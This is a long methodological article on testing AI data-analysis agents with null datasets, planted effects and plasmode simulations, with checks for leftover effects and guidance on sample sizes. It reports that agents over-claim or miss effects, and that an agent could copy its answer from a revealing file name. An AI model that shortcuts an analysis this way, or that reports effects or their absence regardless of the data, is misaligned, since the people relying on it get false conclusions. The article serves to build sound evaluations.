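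A builder should not simply replace the dose column with its knockoff and delete the original, because the knockoff may still carry information about the original dose, and so about any real effect of dose on blood pressure. The knockoff is independent of blood pressure only when an analyst also accounts for the original dose, which is impossible once that column is deleted.

Another method from Candès and colleagues, the conditional randomization test, is more useful here. It estimates how dose depends on the covariates, draws a new dose for each patient from that distribution, and leaves the other columns unchanged. This extends the weighted coin toss from a yes/no treatment to any kind of predictor. A builder can give the agent one table made this way. A poor estimate makes the doses less realistic, but the null is still true. However, the ages and blood pressures still belong to real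 patients, so the agent may recognise the data if the source dataset is public.

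## How is a known effect planted in a matching dataset?

The best match for a null dataset is a copy of it with an effect added. The two tables have the same patients, columns, file format and random variation in the outcome, and the agent gets the same question about both. If its answers differ, the reason must be either the added effect or the agent's own variation from run to run.

In the example below, the builder assigned an invented drug to four patients by coin toss. The drug does nothing in the null table and lowers blood pressure by 8 mmHg in the planted one.

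| Age | Treatment | Blood pressure, null table | Blood pressure, planted table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | drug | 148 | 140 |
| 34 | no drug | 121 | 121 |
| 66 | no drug | 139 | 139 |
| 52 | drug | 133 | 125 |

By chance, the treated patients in the null table average 10.5 mmHg higher than the untreated ones. In the planted table they average 2.5 mmHg higher. Both tables contain the same chance difference, so the two averages differ by exactly 8 mmHg. Linear regressions on treatment and any one set of covariates would also give treatment estimates exactly 8 mmHg apart.

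The builder has to start from a null table, because the hospital's original records contain an unknown effect, and subtracting 8 from the treated patients' readings there would only produce another unknown effect. The builder also needs to recalculate any column that depends on blood pressure, such as a marker for high readings. The agent should see only one of the two tables in a session, because comparing them would reveal what the builder changed.

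He and colleagues built pairs like this from their databases of advertisements, racing drivers and online shoppers. They put each real outcome on a scale with a standard deviation of about 1. They left these scores unchanged in the null version and added 1 to the score of every treated unit in the other. Because they knew the true effect, they could also check the reported confidence intervals. When a rule picked whichever of ten analyses most strongly rejected the true effect, the 95% intervals contained that effect only 92.0% to 92.5% of the time, compared with about 95% for analyses fixed in advance.

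### What a pair of answers shows

| Answer on the null table | Answer on the planted table | Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Effect | Discerning | The answer follows the data |
| Effect | Effect | Over-claiming | The agent reports effects whether or not they exist |
| No effect | No effect | Over-cautious | The agent misses real effects |
| Effect | No effect | Reversed | A guess, an accident of chance or a misread question |

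An answer of "effect" on the planted table should count only if the agent gets the direction right.

An agent that ignores the data can still produce discerning pairs. If it answers "effect" at random 40% of the time, 24% of its pairs (0.6 × 0.4) will be discerning, but another 24% will be reversed. Subtracting the share of reversed pairs from the share of discerning ones therefore gives a fairer measure, which equals the agent's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. For Qwen3-32B in Liu's experiment, it would be only 4 percentage points (44% minus 40%).

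Many earlier agents were too cautious. *BioDSA-1K* (2025), a benchmark of biomedical hypotheses, found that agents missed true findings more often than they reported false ones in nearly every setting. On questions about biomarkers, for example, one GPT-4o agent had error rates of 16.4% for missed findings and 9.0% for false ones. These rates alone don't show whether a better analyst could have found what the agent missed.

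The builder can add a third table in which the drug raises blood pressure. An agent that expects blood-pressure drugs to work can get the planted table right without opening it, but it will get this one wrong. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* used a similar design for 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. It compared the original data with two edited versions, one that lacked the evidence for the answer and one in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. For example, one edit deleted the gene in question, and another moved a gene's activity to a different cell type. A statistic chosen in advance confirmed that each edit had worked.

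Three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. They answered correctly and also responded properly to both edits only 41% of the time. When the evidence was missing, the models said in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

The multiple-choice format caused part of this by forcing the models to choose. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit that Claude Code agents earned for answers the data no longer supported. A builder should therefore let an agent answer "no effect" or "the data are insufficient". Each version also needs its own answer key, since an agent that followed the altered evidence would be wrong under the original key.

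To measure run-to-run variation, the same project also shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed identifiers, which should not affect the answer. The models gave the same answer 98% of the time, just as often as when they analysed the unmodified data twice.

### Setting the strength of the signal

Rewolinski and colleagues, who gave Codex shuffled versions of eleven public datasets, also gave it versions with a signal of known strength. For each dataset, they fitted a linear regression of the outcome on all the predictors and used the fitted values as the signal. They then added normally distributed noise to make a new outcome. The strength of the signal is the proportion of variance explained, or PVE, which is the share of the new outcome's variance that comes from the fitted values:

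PVE = Var(fit) / (Var(fit) + σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Solving for σ gives

σ = √(Var(fit) × (1 − PVE) / PVE).

Suppose half the hospital's patients take a drug that lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg, and treatment is the only predictor. The fitted values lie 2 mmHg above or below the average, so their variance is 4. For a proportion of variance explained (PVE) of 10%, the noise must have a standard deviation of √(4 × 0.9 / 0.1) = 6 mmHg. For 1%, it must be √(4 × 0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 19.9 mmHg. For 0%, the formula would require infinite noise, so Rewolinski and colleagues dropped the fitted values and drew the outcome from a normal distribution with the original mean and standard deviation.

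They ran Codex 25 times on each dataset at signal strengths of 0%, 1% and 10%. At 0%, its average answer was a no for every dataset and similar to its answers on the shuffled tables. As the signal grew, its answers generally moved towards yes and away from those on the shuffled tables, though not for every dataset. At intermediate strengths, some averages were still below 50 but clearly different from those on the shuffled tables. This suggests that the agent noticed something but didn't think it justified a yes. None of the eleven original datasets produced this result.

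For the questions about extramarital affairs and dyslexic readers, a stronger signal moved Codex's answers towards no, because both questions name a direction and the fitted relationship ran the opposite way. A builder who expected a yes for any signal would wrongly count these answers as missed effects. It is safer to choose the sign of the planted effect and write the answer key from it.

The method needs three changes to produce a matched pair. First, the builder should set the strength of the planted effect separately, because the PVE covers all the predictors together. Suppose that patients over 60 have blood pressure 20 mmHg higher than younger ones, that each age group makes up half the table, and that a randomly assigned drug lowers blood pressure by 2 mmHg. The fitted values have a variance of 100 from age and 1 from the drug. At a PVE of 10%, the drug explains only about 0.1% of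 the variation in blood pressure, and a sound analysis of 1,000 patients would detect its effect less than 20% of the time. An agent that answered "no effect" would look over-cautious without having done anything wrong.

The second problem is that the outcome's spread changes with the strength of the signal. In the 4 mmHg example, blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg at a PVE of 1% but only 6.3 mmHg at 10%, which is implausibly narrow for hospital patients. To keep the total variance fixed at V, the builder can multiply the fitted values' deviations from their average by √(PVE × V / Var(fit)) and add noise with variance (1 − PVE) × V. With V = 400 and a PVE of 10%, the drug effect is 12.6 mmHg, the noise has a standard deviation of 19.0 mmHg, and the outcome's standard deviation stays at 20 mmHg.

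Third, normal noise produces impossible values for counts and yes/no outcomes, just as shuffled residuals do. Red card counts become decimals, some of them negative, and mortgage decisions become values such as 0.43.

Rounding can create false interactions, so it is a risky fix when the analysis is looking for them. When Rahul and colleagues simulated questionnaire answers with no interactions, their method found a false one in 4.7% of datasets when the answers to single items were continuous, but in 20% when they were rounded to whole numbers. It is better to generate the outcome from a model designed for counts or yes/no values, as plasmode simulation can.

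### How large the effect should be

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. For a predictor that explains 1% of the variance, the correlation with the outcome is r = 0.1. In a table of n rows, the estimated effect is on average

r√n / √(1 − r²)

standard errors from zero. With 400 rows that is 2.0, and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level succeeds about 52% of the time. With 1,000 rows it is 3.2, and the test succeeds about 89% of the time. In the hospital's table, this is the drug that lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg.

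Even a perfect analyst will therefore fail on many pairs. The table below shows how often an analyst who always runs one sound test would produce each pattern if both datasets share the same noise and the planted effect explains 1% of the variance.

| Pattern | 400 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 49% | 86% |
| Over-claiming | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Over-cautious | 46% | 9% |
| Reversed | 2.5% | 2.5% |

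Even sound work can produce the reversed pattern, in which the analyst reports an effect in the null table but not in the planted one. If chance makes the treated patients' blood pressure significantly higher in the null table, a planted drop of similar size cancels the difference in the other table. An analyst who follows the test correctly will then be wrong about both tables.

An agent's sensitivity is hard to interpret without knowing the power of a sound analysis on the same tables. Detecting the effect in 48% of tables with 400 rows is close to the best achievable if a sound test would do only slightly better, but poor if a sound test would almost never miss the effect. When an effect explains 0.1% of the variance in 400 rows, a sound test has only about a 10% chance of detecting it, so a miss doesn't show that the agent is a poor analyst.

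Very large effects are uninformative for the opposite reason. He and colleagues added an effect of one standard deviation, and most of their experiments had 3,000 units, which puts the effect about 27 standard errors from zero. This suited their purpose of checking the confidence intervals, but it would not distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. A builder can plant effects of several sizes in otherwise identical tables, including one that a sound test detects 80% to 90% of the time.

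Confounding lowers power, so the builder should calculate power for the table that the agent will see. Suppose 80% of older patients and 20% of younger ones take the drug. Comparing treated and untreated patients within each age group then gives a standard error 25% larger than in a randomised trial with the same number of patients and the same noise, because there are few untreated older patients and few treated younger ones. With 1,000 patients, the chance of detecting a drop of 4 mmHg falls from 89% to about 72%.

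A large table, by contrast, can make a trivial effect highly significant. When Rewolinski and colleagues used data with a PVE of 1% as their comparison group instead of pure noise, Codex's average answer was already yes for the football and mortgage datasets. They suggest this version of the check for users who need an effect large enough to act on, such as a school deciding whether smaller classes justify the cost of more teachers. The question to the agent should specify whether it means any effect at all or one that matters in practice.

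Higher sensitivity is also of little value if it comes from more false positives. Huang and colleagues therefore require first that POPPER control its false-positive rate, and they compare power only among systems that meet this requirement.

### Plasmode simulation

A plasmode is a dataset that comes from real data but in which some of the truth is known. Schreck, Saadati and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Plasmode Simulations*, trace the word to a 1967 monograph by Cattell and Jaspers and distinguish two kinds. Biologists can make one in the laboratory by taking samples from a single population, dividing them at random into two groups and adding a known amount of a gene's transcript. Statisticians make the other kind by computer, in two steps:

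1. Draw patients at random from a real table, with replacement, and keep each one's covariates together.
2. Choose a model for the outcome, set the size of each effect, and generate a new outcome for every patient.

A plasmode keeps the real correlations between covariates, so the builder doesn't have to describe them. The builder sets the drug's effect but can take the covariates' effects from a model fitted to the original data, so that older patients, for example, still have worse outcomes. But a plasmode contains only the kinds of patient in the source dataset, while a full simulation can also produce rare or extreme cases.

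The method works for any type of outcome. Suppose the outcome is death within a year, and the builder uses the model

log-odds of death = −5 + 0.06 × age + b × treatment,

where treatment is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for the rest. For the null table, b = 0. For the planted table, b = −0.69, which halves the odds. A treated 70-year-old then has a 31% risk of death in the null table and an 18% risk in the planted one.

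To give both tables the same noise, the builder draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each patient and records a death in each table if the number is below the patient's risk in that table. If this patient's number is 0.25, he dies in the null table and survives in the planted one. If it is 0.60, he survives in both. Untreated patients have the same outcome in both tables.

The answer key has to give the effect in the same terms as the question. The drug lowers the risk by about 13 percentage points at age 70 but by only 6 points at age 50, although b is the same for everyone. If the question is how much the drug reduces deaths overall, the builder has to calculate each patient's risk with and without the drug and average the differences.

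Resampling also creates duplicates. A sample of 1,000 drawn with replacement from 1,000 patients contains about 632 different people, and an agent may notice that many rows have identical covariates. Statisticians resample because they need thousands of datasets to measure a method's average error, but a builder who needs only a few tables can use each patient once.

### Keeping the real treatment or generating a new one

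A plasmode can keep each patient's real treatment or generate a new one from the covariates. Shaw, Gruber and colleagues (2025) showed in *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies* that keeping the real treatment can make good methods look bad, even though it seems more realistic.

Suppose patients in the source data were given the drug by coin toss, and the treated patients happened to be slightly older. Such chance differences would average out over many simulated datasets if each one assigned the drug by new coin tosses. But if every simulated dataset keeps the original assignment, the treated patients tend to be older every time, and a plain comparison gives an error in the same direction every time. The method then appears to have a bias that it does not have. Shaw and colleagues found this even for randomised treatments. A larger source dataset doesn't fix the problem, because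 the bias shrinks only as fast as the standard error.

The methods most affected rely on the propensity score, a patient's probability of receiving the treatment given the covariates. Weighting, for example, gives more influence to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. This requires every patient to have some chance of receiving either treatment, given their covariates. But in a plasmode that keeps the original treatments, a patient who appears five times has the same treatment each time.

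In one scenario, Shaw and colleagues used each approach to simulate 100,000 datasets of 10,000 people, with an outcome that occurred in 5% of people. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true effect.

| Method | Treatment kept | Treatment regenerated |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity-score matching | 8.5% | −0.1% |
| Propensity-score weighting | 9.4% | −0.1% |
| Regression adjusted for the propensity score | 9.9% | 1.3% |
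| Regression with the correct outcome model | 0.0% | 0.0% |

They also tried both approaches on the health records of people who had started antidepressants or psychotherapy for depression. The differences were smaller there, and most methods' confidence intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should. Regenerating the treatment preserved its correlations with the covariates almost exactly, so the data lost little realism.

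If a builder makes 50 tables from one source and keeps the original treatment assignments in all of them, the tables test the agent on the same accidental imbalance 50 times. The builder can avoid this by drawing new assignments for each pair of tables and using the same ones in both tables of the pair.

### Why a plasmode can refute but not certify

Karim (2026), in *A Plasmode Benchmark Can Refute but Cannot Certify*, agrees that treatments should be regenerated but finds that the harm from keeping them depends on how detailed the covariates are. He used records of 5,735 critically ill patients with 50 covariates, where almost every patient had a unique combination of covariate values. When he kept the treatments, 95% confidence intervals from a method that uses flexible machine-learning models contained the true effect only 29% of the time, compared with 94% when he regenerated the treatments.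 When he kept the treatments but replaced the covariates with six broad groups, the intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time, because each group included both treated and untreated patients.

Simpler methods did well even when the treatments were kept and the covariates were detailed. Karim warns that this doesn't show the data were sound, because those methods were too rigid to detect the problem.

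Even after regenerating treatments, the builder still has to choose a formula for the outcome, and any method that uses the same formula has an unfair advantage. Karim compared an ordinary regression-based method with two that also model who gets treated. When the regression had the same form as the builder's formula, its typical error was 0.013, against 0.018 and 0.016 for the others. When Karim added a curve and an interaction to the formula but not to the regression, the regression's error rose to 0.028, while the others had errors of 0.019 and 0.015.

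Many agents will start with a standard regression. If the builder generates deaths from the logistic formula above, an agent that runs a logistic regression on age and treatment will have the right model without checking anything. Adding a curved effect of age, or making the drug work better in some patients than others, would show whether the agent checks that its model fits.

Karim concludes that a plasmode can refute a general claim about a method but can't prove one. If a method is supposed to work under certain conditions, a single simulation in which those conditions hold and the method fails disproves the claim. If the method succeeds, that shows only that it works in that simulation. Extending the result to a real hospital requires assuming that the hospital's data are no harder to analyze, which the simulation can't test. A failure outside the stated conditions doesn't refute the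 claim either, so Karim doesn't count the 29% result against the machine-learning method's guarantee, which doesn't cover data in which each kind of patient gets only one treatment.

In a matched pair, an agent that repeatedly misses an effect that a simple, sound test finds is not a reliable analyst of such tables. Even if it finds the effect, it may fail on records with a more complicated structure.

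### Positive controls in epidemiology

Epidemiologists also need to test their methods on real records. Schuemie and colleagues (2018) state in *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* that a gold standard should include both negative and positive controls. Their negative controls are outcomes that none of the treatments under study could plausibly cause, such as an ingrown nail in a study of depression treatments.

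Some antidepressants may be associated with ingrown nails without causing them, because doctors prescribe these drugs mainly to elderly people, who have more ingrown nails. A sound analysis should remove that association and find no effect. Such a negative control is a naturally occurring conditional null, with all the confounding of real records. Its weakness is that researchers must rely on medical knowledge to rule out an effect, since nobody built the data without one.

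Real positive controls are harder to find than negative ones. According to *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, researchers may know that a drug causes a side effect without knowing how often. Even an estimate from a randomised trial may not apply to the patients in a database, because trials admit only certain people. Epidemiologists therefore make synthetic positive controls from negative ones. One method models who is likely to have the outcome, then resamples people with a high predicted probability and adds them to the treated group. If 50 treated patients had ingrown nails, adding about 50 more cases would roughly double the risk. The new cases resemble people who were already at risk, so they preserve confounding from recorded covariates, but they may not preserve confounding from unrecorded ones.

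*Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* uses 160 negative controls and makes three positive controls from each, with effect sizes of 1.5, 2 and 4. It estimates the effect for each negative control and shifts the likelihood of that estimate by the chosen amount. This works for comparing statistical methods, but it produces no new patient records, so a builder who wants an agent to analyse the data has to add the extra cases to the table.

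## How can a builder check that the data really contain no effect?

A mistake in the code, or a column the builder overlooked, can leave an effect in a table that should have none. The main check is to repeat the whole construction thousands of times with new random numbers and run the reference analysis on every table. For the hospital, the analysis might be a linear regression of blood pressure on treatment, age and sex. The check takes little compute because it doesn't need an agent.

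### What the p-values should look like

If the null hypothesis and the analysis's other assumptions hold, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Across many tests, about 5% of the p-values should be below 0.05 and another 5% between 0.50 and 0.55, so a histogram of them should be roughly flat. The share below 0.05 will vary a little by chance. *p-Value Histograms* (Breheny, Stromberg and Lambert, 2018) reports that 1,000 independent tests of true null hypotheses will produce more than 62 p-values below 0.05 less than 5% of the time. In a smaller check, *Measured or Real?* (2026) shuffled the results of each of four language-model benchmarks 200 times and found at least one false difference in 5.0% to 7.0% of the shuffles. These figures are consistent with the intended 5%, but 200 shuffles are too few to distinguish a true rate of 5% from one of 7%.

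The average estimated effect is more sensitive than the share of significant results. Suppose a faulty procedure leaves a drug effect of 0.3 mmHg in tables of 1,000 patients, half of them treated, where blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg. The share of significant results would rise only from 5% to 5.6%, which is too small a change to detect reliably with 1,000 tables. But each estimate has a standard error of about 1.26 mmHg, so the average of 1,000 estimates has a standard error of about 0.04 mmHg, and 0.3 mmHg is more than seven standard errors from zero.

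Together, the two measures help to locate a problem:

| p-values below 0.05 | Average estimate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Near zero | No sign of a problem |
| More than 5% | Not zero | An effect has survived, or the analysis omits a covariate |
| More than 5% | Near zero | The analysis underestimates chance variation |
| Less than 5% | Near zero | The analysis overestimates chance variation |

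Duplicate patients produce the third pattern. If an error in merging files copies every patient's row, including treatment and blood pressure, 1,000 rows describe only 500 people. The regression treats the rows as 1,000 independent patients, which makes its standard error too small by a factor of √2. About 17% of the p-values will be below 0.05, although the drug does nothing.

Fewer than 5% of p-values can fall below 0.05 when the table is too well balanced. Suppose the builder assigns an invented drug to exactly half the patients over 60 and exactly half the younger ones. The older patients' blood pressure is 20 mmHg higher on average. The treated and untreated groups then have the same mix of ages in every table, but a comparison that ignores age still counts the variation due to age as noise. Only about 2.4% of its p-values will be below 0.05. Adjusting for age brings the rate back to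 5%.

The builder needs new tables for this check, and can't just test many columns of one table, because those columns may be correlated. Breheny and colleagues describe an experiment on 536 genes whose p-values had a large spike near 0.9. The genes were so strongly correlated that a spike of that size could easily have arisen by chance, even though it looked like an error.

A single table with p = 0.03 is not faulty. If the builder discarded such tables, the remaining ones would lack the chance associations that most often mislead an agent.

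### Traces of the original effect

The reference analysis can detect an effect only in the columns it uses. Suppose the drug lowered blood pressure in the hospital's records, and the builder removed the effect by shuffling the readings. Other parts of the table may still reveal it.

An effect can remain in any column that depends on the old outcome, such as the marker for high blood pressure in an earlier example. An agent that finds fewer marked patients in the treated group will be right about the table, but its report will count as a false positive under the answer key.

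Missing values can have the same result. If doctors ordered a kidney test only for patients with high blood pressure, the gaps in the kidney column will still show who had a high reading, and treated patients will have fewer kidney tests. The order of the rows can also preserve the old readings. If the hospital exported its table with the highest readings first, treated patients will be more common near the bottom, and an agent may find that treatment is associated with patient number. The builder should put the rows in a random order and give the patients new numbers.

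The builder still has the old readings and can use them to search for such traces. After adjusting for age and sex, the builder can test whether the old readings are associated with each remaining column, with its missing values and with the row number. Some harmless columns will also show an association, such as body weight, because heavier people tend to have higher blood pressure. The builder then has to decide whether the drug or the old reading could have influenced each associated column. If so, the safest choice is to delete the column, recalculate it from the new outcome or shuffle it along with the outcome. A builder who shuffled treatment instead should look for traces of the old treatment, such as pharmacy charges.

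An agent could copy its conclusion from a file name like "drug_lowers_bp_final.csv", or from a codebook that describes treatment as "the drug that reduced systolic pressure by 6 mmHg". Statistical tests won't detect either one, so someone has to read every file name, column label, note and hidden spreadsheet tab the agent can open.

### When the standard method fails

Sometimes the data contain no effect but the usual analysis finds one anyway. The best-known example comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) used the three most common fMRI programs, SPM, FSL and AFNI, to analyse scans of healthy people at rest as if they had been doing a task. Any activity that seemed to follow the made-up task was a false positive, as was any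 difference the programs found between two randomly chosen groups.

The researchers ran 3 million group analyses. An earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), describes the design. For each combination of settings, they ran 1,000 analyses, each of 20 or 40 people drawn at random from a larger pool. One of the invented tasks alternated 10 seconds of activity with 10 seconds of rest.

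The programs were meant to limit the chance of any false finding in the whole brain to 5%, and they did so when they tested each voxel separately. But most researchers test clusters instead. The program first picks out voxels that pass a threshold, usually p = 0.01 or p = 0.001, and then tests whether neighbouring ones form a larger cluster than chance would produce. With the lenient threshold of 0.01, false-positive rates reached 70%. In *fMRI clustering and false-positive rates* (2017), Cox, Chen and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, objected to the emphasis on this maximum. They pointed out that most rates were between 20% and 40% with the lenient threshold and between 5% and 15% with the strict one.

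The cluster methods failed because they assumed that the correlation between voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans, distant voxels are more strongly correlated than that curve predicts, so large clusters appear by chance more often than the methods allow for. A permutation test, which doesn't make this assumption, gave a false-positive rate of about 5% in two-group comparisons. The researchers also found a 15-year-old bug in AFNI, but Cox and colleagues found that it usually changed the false-positive rate by no more than about 5 percentage points.

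The original paper stated that its results called into question "the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", roughly the whole literature. A correction changed this to "a number of fMRI studies". In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols regretted the figure, estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the lenient threshold, and added that strong effects in those papers would probably survive a better analysis. Another 13,000 or so had not corrected for multiple tests, which is worse. Researchers changed their methods slowly. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 53% of studies that tested clusters still used a threshold more lenient than 0.001 or did not report one, down from about 61% in an earlier survey.

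Critics also asked whether resting scans are truly null. A comparison of two randomly chosen groups certainly is, but researchers who test a single group must assume that no resting brain activity follows the invented task. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) found that this assumption sometimes failed. In scans from Oulu, Finland, signals near large veins happened to follow the invented tasks, and even the permutation test gave too many false positives. After the researchers cleaned the scans, the permutation test's false-positive rate returned to about 5%, but FSL's standard method still gave too many false positives. Both the vein signals and FSL's method therefore contributed to the original excess.

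One FSL method, FLAME1, had unusually few false positives, partly because of the null data. FLAME1 estimates how much the true response to the task varies from person to person. In the resting scans everyone's true response was zero, so it didn't vary, and any error made the estimate too high. When Eklund and colleagues compared groups who had done a real task and responded equally, FLAME1 produced as many false positives as FSL's ordinary method. A builder who sees unusually few false positives should check whether the null data lack some kind of variation that real data have.

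An agent that ran FSL with its default threshold of 0.01 on resting scans would often report brain activity that wasn't there. These false findings would matter to anyone who relied on them, and the agent would appear to have made them up, even though it had followed standard practice and read the output correctly. The builder therefore needs two reference analyses. One should make as few assumptions as possible, to confirm that the effect is absent. The other should be the method that competent analysts in the field normally use, to provide a baseline for the agent's false-positive rate.

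### When a later step creates an effect

A dispute over gene activity shows how an effect can return after a builder has removed it. RNA sequencing counts the RNA fragments from each gene in a tissue sample, and biologists compare these counts between groups. Li, Ge and colleagues (2022) tested two popular programs used to make this comparison, DESeq2 and edgeR, in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*. They took 109 tumour samples, 51 from before treatment with an immunotherapy drug and 58 from during treatment, and shuffled the "before" and "during" labels 1,000 times.

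DESeq2 reported more differences in the shuffled data than in the original data 85% of the time, and edgeR 79% of the time. Of the 319 genes edgeR reported in the original data, it reported 194 again in at least half of the shuffled datasets. Many of the false findings were immune-related genes, which would have seemed convincing in a study of immunotherapy. Li and colleagues attributed the problem to extreme counts that did not fit the distribution both programs assume. *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods* (Yang, Zhang and Chen, 2024) found that limiting extreme values substantially reduced the false positives.

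Li and colleagues also ran a second experiment, with real differences in the data, to measure sensitivity. They compared samples from two parts of the heart, left the counts of some clearly different genes unchanged, and shuffled the counts of each remaining gene separately. Five of the six methods reported too many of the shuffled genes. Only the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which uses the order of the values rather than their size, kept false discoveries below the target.

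Hejblum, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*, showed that this second comparison was flawed. Some samples contain more RNA fragments in total than others, so analysts normalize the counts, for example by dividing each one by its sample's total. Li and colleagues shuffled the raw counts first, and five of the methods then normalized them. Here is an invented example with two genes:

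| | Heart region A | Heart region B |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled gene, average count | 100 | 100 |
| Unchanged gene, average count | 900 | 1,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Shuffled gene as a share of the total | 10% | 5% |

The shuffled gene has the same average count in both regions, but after normalization it appears twice as active in region A. The Wilcoxon test did well because Li and colleagues ran it without normalization. When Hejblum and colleagues ran it on the normalized data, it also reported too many genes. When they normalized before shuffling, the Wilcoxon test and several of the methods that had seemed to fail controlled false discoveries on the full dataset.

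The original team accepted this criticism in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2024). In their new simulation, the Wilcoxon test had a false discovery rate of 7.9% with normalization and 3.5% without it, against a target of 5%. The criticism does not undermine the first experiment, because Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of whole samples there. Each sample kept its own total, and no real differences remained to distort the totals. Hejblum and colleagues say they share the concern about DESeq2 and edgeR and had already reached similar conclusions.

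Li and colleagues were therefore right that the two programs reported too many false differences in these large datasets, and Hejblum and colleagues were right that the second experiment treated the other methods unfairly. Hejblum's team still prefers dearseq, which it developed and found slightly more sensitive than the Wilcoxon test in large samples. Ge and colleagues prefer the Wilcoxon test because it also controlled false discoveries in small samples.

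A builder could make the same mistake with the hospital's table. Suppose the question is whether the drug changes the share of a patient's bill that comes from laboratory tests. The builder shuffles the test charges, but treated patients still have larger bills because the drug is expensive. When the agent divides test charges by the total bill, it will find a smaller share among treated patients. The builder should calculate the share first and then shuffle it. More generally, the reference analysis should start from the exact files the agent will receive and include the processing an analyst would normally do.

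### When the software generates the wrong data

A builder who uses an existing simulator also has to check its output. Karim (2026), in *When bad adjustment looks good*, examined Plasmode 0.1.0, a package for plasmode simulation in the programming language R. The main R archive withdrew the package from its current collection in 2021, but researchers have continued to use it. For yes/no outcomes, it is supposed to draw each patient's new treatment from a probability based on that patient's covariates, then generate the outcome from the new treatment. Karim found four faults when the user supplies formulas for both steps:

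1. Most patients get a treatment probability calculated for someone else, because the program sorts one copy of the data but not the other.
2. The outcome depends on the patient's original treatment, not on the new one in the finished table.
3. The "true effect" that the package reports does not match the formula that generated the outcomes.
4. The proportions of patients with the treatment and with the outcome can differ from what the user requested. In one test, both were about 24% instead of 30%.

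The package gives no warning of these faults. The first can make a null table too easy to analyze correctly. Karim simulated a drug with no effect in a group where treatment depended strongly on the covariates. An unadjusted comparison should have been wrong by about 30 percentage points, but with the faulty package it was wrong by only 0.5 points, because the link between covariates and treatment had almost disappeared. Analyses that deliberately left out half the covariates looked as accurate as correct ones, but they were wrong by 10 to 11 points once Karim fixed the fault.

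Running only the reference analysis would not reveal this problem, because the drug still has no effect and a sound analysis still finds none. The builder should also run the faulty analysis that the table is meant to expose. If age is supposed to create a misleading difference between treated and untreated patients, a regression that omits age should show that difference.

Karim also recommends rerunning the simulator with the source rows in a different order, which should make no material difference. With Plasmode 0.1.0, the error of the unadjusted comparison ranged from −7 to +30 percentage points depending on the order.

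The second and third faults have no consequences when the effect is zero, so a builder who tests only null tables will miss them. Karim fixed the first fault and asked the package to double the odds of the outcome, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.693 in a logistic regression. He then fitted a model with both treatment columns. The coefficient was 0.696 for the original treatment and 0.017 for the new one, which is the only one an analyst would normally use. If a builder used this software to plant an effect, an agent that correctly reported no effect would be marked as over-cautious.

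## How many datasets does a fair verdict need?

One false positive on one null dataset is compatible with any false-positive rate from 2.5% to 100%, so it is almost no evidence of how often an agent reports false findings. The transcript can still prove that the agent made a mistake, as it did when Codex treated two large p-values as support for a yes on the shuffled affairs data. But finding out whether an agent does this one time in five or one time in 200 requires more datasets.

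### New datasets or repeated runs

An agent's answer depends partly on which null dataset the builder drew. If the treated patients have much lower blood pressure by chance, even a careful agent will probably report an effect. The answer can also vary between runs on the same dataset, because language models generate text partly at random. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, found that runs on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their text and then follow different strategies.

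Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two sources of variation. Suppose an agent analyses N null datasets R times each, and q is the probability that it reports an effect on a particular dataset. The variance of its measured false-positive rate is

(σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N,

where σ_b² is the variance of q between datasets, and μ_w is the average of q(1 − q), the variance between runs on the same dataset. Extra runs shrink only μ_w / R, while extra datasets shrink the whole expression.

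Liu measured this split by giving each agent some of the simulated return series three times. Differences between runs on the same series accounted for 26% of the variance in Claude Opus 5.5's decisions, 41% in GPT-6.1 Sol's and 46% in GPT-6.1 Terra's. The table shows what 100 runs would achieve for an agent with Opus's 26% share and 34% false-positive rate.

| Null datasets | Runs on each | Standard error of the false-positive rate |
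|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 5 | 9.4 points |
| 10 | 10 | 13 points |
| 1 | 100 | 41 points |

A hundred runs on one dataset measure precisely how the agent handles that dataset's chance patterns, but give very little information about how it would handle another dataset. A builder who treated five runs on each of 20 datasets as 100 independent results would report a standard error of 4.7 points, half the true value. Zhou and colleagues found an understatement of the same size on 99 programming problems that 16 models each attempted five times. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed their correct intervals by at most 23%. For Liu's three agents, the same formula gives limits of 14% to 27%.

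Drawing random rows from one null dataset does not produce new datasets either. *Inference after coding agents* explains that such subsamples all come from the same parent and may inherit its peculiarities. The builder should instead repeat the shuffle or the random assignment on the source dataset. Even then, 200 shuffles of one hospital's table show only how the agent behaves on that hospital's patients, so a broader claim requires several source datasets.

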